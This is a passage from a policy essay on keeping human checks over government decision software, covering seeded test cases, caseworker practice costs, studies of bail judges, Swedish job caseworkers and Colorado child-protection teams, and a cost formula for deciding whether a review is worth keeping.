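| Half a day of failure training per caseworker every three months | 125 |
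| A takeover drill for ten caseworkers for a day | 75 |
| 100 seeded cases, with 25 of them newly written | 125 |
| Total | 800 |

This is slightly more than 5 percent of the caseworkers' 15,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Automation probably saved the office far more time, since deciding the 80,000 automated claims by hand would take 40,000 hours a month. But a finance department that has already counted those savings will see five people doing work that software could do for almost nothing.

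A small agency could start with a quota of half a percent of claims and a drill twice a year. The quota is the last thing to cut, because it provides both practice and an estimate of the software's errors, and its 800 claims are real work that the software would otherwise do. Adaptive returns are easier to give up, since the evidence for their main advantage over a quota comes from one laboratory experiment.

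### Officials who resent or recognise the tests

Staff have reason to dislike an employer that plants errors to test them. An agency should tell them that some cases contain planted errors, roughly how common these cases are and what it does with the results, without revealing which cases they are. It should also publish the software's error rate alongside the share of errors that officials catch, so that the software is assessed as well as the staff.

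Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the EU requires extra training for those below a threshold. In a benefits agency with only a few seeded cases per person, such consequences would be unfair and unreliable. They would also give officials a reason to override whenever they suspected a test, which would improve their scores but harm real claimants. Team results are enough to show that a screen, a workload or a training course needs changing.

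People may learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system for inserting fictional threats into X-ray images of bags. In about one image in six, the threat was at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. This distorted the results only slightly, as the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 without such images. Placing threats in bags that were too simple distorted the results more. When the researchers left out those images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower.

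Officials may be able to spot a planted benefit claim from an out-of-sequence case number, unusually clean scans or the lack of any record of the phone calls that real claimants make. Old claims with changed names and details are more convincing than invented ones. An agency can test how convincing its planted claims are by asking a few officials to sort a mixed pile into real and planted files. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate means little. The agency also has to retire cases that officials have begun to discuss with each other. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and scores still rose slowly towards the maximum.

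Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who reports a suspected threat and learns that it is not a fictional one may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, an official who queries a file and immediately learns that it isn't a test could drop a justified suspicion. It is therefore better to give feedback at the end of the day, after she has decided the file.

### Protecting claimants

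A manual quota filled by random selection makes some people wait longer than others with identical claims. The software may process one parent's claim in a minute while her neighbour's waits for an official. Random selection gives both the same chance of delay, but the one who has to wait may be unable to pay the rent. The agency should therefore apply the same deadline to both claims and return a claim to the software if no official has reached it in time. It can exclude emergency payments from the quota and let staff practise on copies of those claims.

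The two parents could also receive different amounts. An official who is out of practice may make more mistakes than the software, and the claimant has not agreed to have their case used for practice. Comparing the official's result with the software's before issuing a notice removes most of this risk. It also catches some software errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, so people in the quota may on average receive better decisions than everyone else.

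Seeded cases also carry the risk that a planted error takes effect as a real decision. If an official approves one, the software must not send a letter, make a payment or record a debt. A claim from an invented person is the safest kind of test, if the agency stops it from going beyond the official's screen and removes it from the statistics and from any data used to train the software. The airport method, which places a false threat in a real bag, would mean displaying a wrong amount on a real person's file. An agency that does this must restore the right amount and have someone review the file again before anything takes effect, even if the testing system crashes halfway through.

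A conscientious official may also phone the invented claimant's employer, as the agency would want. The number should reach a colleague who can supply the missing payslip, because a failed call would show her that the file is a test.

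## When does a human check improve decisions enough to keep it?

For the office with 100 caseworkers, practice and testing would take about 800 hours a month. That is worth the time only if the officials' checks improve decisions. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they usually don't. He read 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee these algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

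Green's main objection is that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides tend to make results worse. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool would have released.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, but that letting it change sentences brings back the concerns that led the court to require discretion.

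Green thinks that an agency that trusts an algorithm only when officials override it often should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of real oversight, which Green considers backwards.

### What Green would require instead

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

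When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

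The agency must also show that people can do the oversight it plans. Green suggests testing the algorithm with laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use it, and monitoring those officials after launch. The public or an elected body must also approve the agency's report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

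Green concedes that better design could improve oversight by an unknown amount. He also mentions the benefit of deciding before seeing the system's output and notes that Allegheny County's hotline staff did override many errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban go further, writing that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces bias. They cite Green's article for this, although it argues nearly the opposite.

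A stronger reply to Green is that most of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Checking a benefit calculation is usually easier than making a prediction. Staff can also notice a fault in the whole system, as they did in Michigan, even if they can't fix individual cases. Green's own procedure could also become a formality, because an agency that wants a system will write a favourable report. A short experiment before launch can't show how many errors officials will catch in their third year of using the system.

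### Bail judges

The most careful test of overrides comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

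The law requires these judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The researchers could therefore compare each judge with the algorithm on a single measure, misconduct among the people released. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

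Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But judges received cases more or less at random, so their defendants were similar on average. The researchers took everyone below a given risk score and compared misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges. They then used the trend to estimate misconduct under a hypothetical judge who released the whole group.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

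The better judges seem to have benefited from information the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions using only the facts available to both judge and software. The better judges outperformed these predictions of their own decisions, so the other information they considered was helping. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

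A court can't keep only the best tenth of judges. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably, and years of experience didn't distinguish them from the rest. The setting was also poor for human judgement, because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

Judges follow or reject advice for reasons besides information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because it protected judges from blame if a release went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain. Misconduct hardly changed,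 so public pressure made judges follow advice more often without making their decisions more accurate.

### Swedish employment caseworkers

Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025) applied the same method to Sweden's Public Employment Service. An algorithm predicted whether a jobseeker would find work within six months and recommended either a support programme or an independent job search. The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked appointments without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so the pairing was close to random.

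Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases. Among the people they left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the algorithm's ranking. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm was only modestly better than random guessing, classifying 68 percent of outcomes correctly compared with 57 percent, and the agency replaced it in 2023. Caseworkers did half a percentage point better than random assignment according to the study's results table, but worse according to a sentence in the text.

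Total employment after six months was also slightly lower among jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the advice more often. After 12 months the difference was no longer statistically significant, and some programmes may take longer than that to produce benefits.

Caseworkers had to record a reason when the algorithm recommended job-search help but they let the person search alone. These records give an unusually direct view of what caseworkers knew beyond the software's data.

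| Reason for letting the person search alone | People | Share who found work, compared with the average jobseeker searching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker expects a quick return to work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Gets help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
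| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

Knowing about a job offer was valuable, and caseworkers' general impressions had some value too. Deferring to people who declined help was a poor way to identify those who could manage without it. But the agency's eligibility guidelines exclude company directors and people who already get help elsewhere. A caseworker who applied those guidelines had a proper reason to override, and evaluating her decisions by employment alone counts that override against her.

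Caseworkers also narrowed the gap between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16 percent of immigrants and 7 percent of Swedish-born jobseekers, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers sent 15 percent of immigrants and 13 percent of Swedish-born jobseekers, and employment in the Swedish-born group fell a little. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight an agency gives to equal access.

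### A field experiment in child protection

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for people and software working together. In a Colorado county, teams of about six social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers randomly chose the households for which a team could see a risk score. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. The main hospital results cover the 3,431 referred in its first year.

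Hospital visits for injuries fell by six percentage points, or 29 percent, among children whose scores the teams could see. The teams chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. When the score was available, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later, and investigators found injuries more often in the homes they visited.

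The score summarised a family's history and did not include the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that with the history already summarised, teams gave more attention to custody, to other children in the home and to what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. This trial suggests that a score can improve decisions without high scores leading to more investigations, although the Douglas County transcripts had made such tools look almost useless.

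However, the experiment tested the effect of giving people an algorithm. It didn't test the effect of adding human oversight to an algorithm, because no group of families had the software decide alone, partly because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated a best case for the software by assuming that any child whom only the humans would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case, but the difference could be due to chance.

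The three studies don't contradict one another, because the bail and Swedish studies compare people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while the child-protection trial compares people using an algorithm with people alone. They also differ in what the human could add. The social workers had the new allegation, which was often the most important fact in the case, while most of what the bail judges knew beyond the score was in a short report. A human check is most promising where the reviewer has, or can quickly get, a relevant fact that the software lacks.

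### Four ways to use people

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people involved in individual decisions, with the time, training and power to overturn the software. This gives some protection to claimants whose circumstances the software's designers didn't foresee, and it keeps staff in practice. It is also the most expensive arrangement, since checking 100,000 files at six minutes each takes 10,000 hours. If the reviewers are like most of the bail judges, their checks will also make decisions worse. Having a person review every case makes sense when a mistake could cause someone to lose a home or a child, and when the agency has evidence that its reviewers are capable.

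Finland's unemployment authorities and German tax offices concentrate human review on selected cases. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) offers a theory for this, in which an official can override a default rule only a limited number of times and should do so only when the gain exceeds the value of saving that override for later. Suppose she has one override and two cases left. If overriding the rule in the second case has a 1 percent chance of a gain worth 6,000 minutes and otherwise gains nothing, saving the override is worth 60 minutes on average, so she should not use it for a gain of 50 minutes in the first. She should hold back when a few cases could bring far larger gains than the rest, but she may as well use her overrides early when all gains are about the same size.

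The model assumes that the decision-maker can see the gain from an override before making it. A benefits official has to open the file to see that gain, so the agency needs a good way to choose files for review, plus a random sample to find what that selection misses. In data from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers' overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This pattern may only reflect staffing, but caseworkers may also have less discretion left when a person in real need comes in on a Friday.

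Angelova and colleagues partly support full automation. They conclude that automating release could substantially reduce misconduct but would also lose the contribution of the best judges. Green accepts full automation for decisions that need little discretion, if the algorithm has passed a rigorous test. Kela's automatic child benefit is probably such a case. Appeals alone are not enough, so the agency also has to audit a random sample of decisions and, when it finds a fault, correct every affected decision without waiting for people to apply.

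Green recommends leaving a decision to people when the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs judgement. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also say that agencies should avoid algorithms that don't suit the task. An official who works without the software knows that the decision is hers and practises making it every day. But in the Colorado trial, children came to more harm when teams worked without the score, so refusing a useful tool can also hurt people.

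For ordinary benefit claims, concentrating people on selected cases looks best, as long as the agency can tell which files are risky.

### Letting a skill lapse on purpose

If software handles simple claims well, an agency could decide to stop keeping staff in practice at processing them by hand. This is reasonable when the practice costs more than it would save in a breakdown. But the agency should make the decision openly and arrange a substitute for the skill, so that it doesn't discover the loss during an outage.

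A second system is the most complete replacement for a human check. A separate team writes it from the law, and the agency runs it alongside the main system and sends any disagreement to an official. The second system catches coding errors and takes over when the main one breaks down. If both systems read the same register, however, neither catches an outdated salary in it, and a cyberattack that locks the register stops both.

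A reserve team is cheaper but can cover only a small part of the work. In the office where software settles 80,000 claims a month, handling them all manually would take about 267 full-time staff at half an hour per claim. Ten people could handle 3,000 a month, which is less than 4 percent. That may be enough to cover claimants with no other income, if the agency has already decided how to identify them.

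The agency could also plan to suspend decisions safely. Debts, penalties and cuts in benefit can usually wait, and the person concerned is rarely worse off for the delay. Payments have to continue, so existing claimants would go on receiving last month's amount and new ones would get a provisional sum. If 3 percent of 80,000 payments would have changed that month, by €150 on average, paying the old amounts would cause about €360,000 in over- and underpayments. That is a modest error compared with the benefit of paying everyone else correctly and on time. The agency needs to obtain legal authority for such payments in advance and to promise not to demand overpayments back all at once.

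All three replacements still need a few people who understand the whole decision. Someone has to decide which system is right when two disagree, update the software when the law changes, and hear appeals. AccComp's experience shows the danger of relying on one person for this. A handful of officials who regularly decide both ordinary claims and appeals would be much safer.

### A test for keeping a check

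The earlier model compared the value of a check with the time it takes. To decide whether to keep a check permanently, an agency also has to allow for wrong overrides, for harm that it could undo later, and for the cost of keeping reviewers competent. A check is worth keeping when

error rate × net catch rate × harm × lasting share > time for the check + upkeep.

The net catch rate is the number of errors that reviewers fix, minus the correct decisions they spoil, divided by the errors the software made. If the software makes 20 errors and a reviewer fixes 12 but spoils two correct decisions, her net catch rate is 50 percent. If she fixes 16 and spoils 12, it is 20 percent. A reviewer who spoils more decisions than she fixes has a negative rate. The lasting share is the part of the harm that remains after an appeal or a later correction. Upkeep is the practice and testing time per check.

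Suppose software that handles parking permit renewals for residents wrongly refuses 1 percent of them. Each wrong refusal does harm equivalent to 60 minutes, and a phone call undoes 90 percent of that harm. With a net catch rate of 50 percent, each human check prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 × 0.1 = 0.03 minutes of harm, or about two seconds, which is less time than any official needs to read a file. The agency should drop the check, answer the phone promptly and audit a small sample each month.

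Suppose instead that the software decides to end people's disability benefits, that it is wrong in 5 percent of these cases, and that each error does harm worth 20,000 minutes. Back pay undoes 40 percent of that harm, but the lost home or worsened illness remains, so the lasting harm is 12,000 minutes. A review takes 90 minutes and upkeep adds 30. With a net catch rate of 50 percent, each review prevents an average of 300 minutes of lasting harm and takes 120 minutes, including upkeep. It stops being worthwhile if the net catch rate falls below 20 percent.

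An agency should also compare the review with letting an official decide without the software. Suppose she would spend 200 minutes on each case and get 3 percent of them wrong. She would need no separate practice to maintain her skills, because she would use them on every case.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Lasting harm per case | Staff time per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 5% | 600 minutes | 0 minutes | 600 minutes |
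| Software, with a good review (net catch rate 50%) | 2.5% | 300 minutes | 120 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Software, with a weak review (net catch rate 10%) | 4.5% | 540 minutes | 120 minutes | 660 minutes |
| Official alone | 3% | 360 minutes | 200 minutes | 560 minutes |

These figures are invented, and the net catch rate is the one an agency is least likely to know. The test also can't override a claimant's legal right to have a person consider her case. If that right applies, the agency has to either provide a good review or have an official decide alone.

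If the review is good, keeping both the software and the official is clearly best. If the review is weak and the agency can't improve it, the official should decide without the software. An agency that asked only whether the weak review was worth its cost would drop the review and keep the software, and more people would wrongly lose their benefit.
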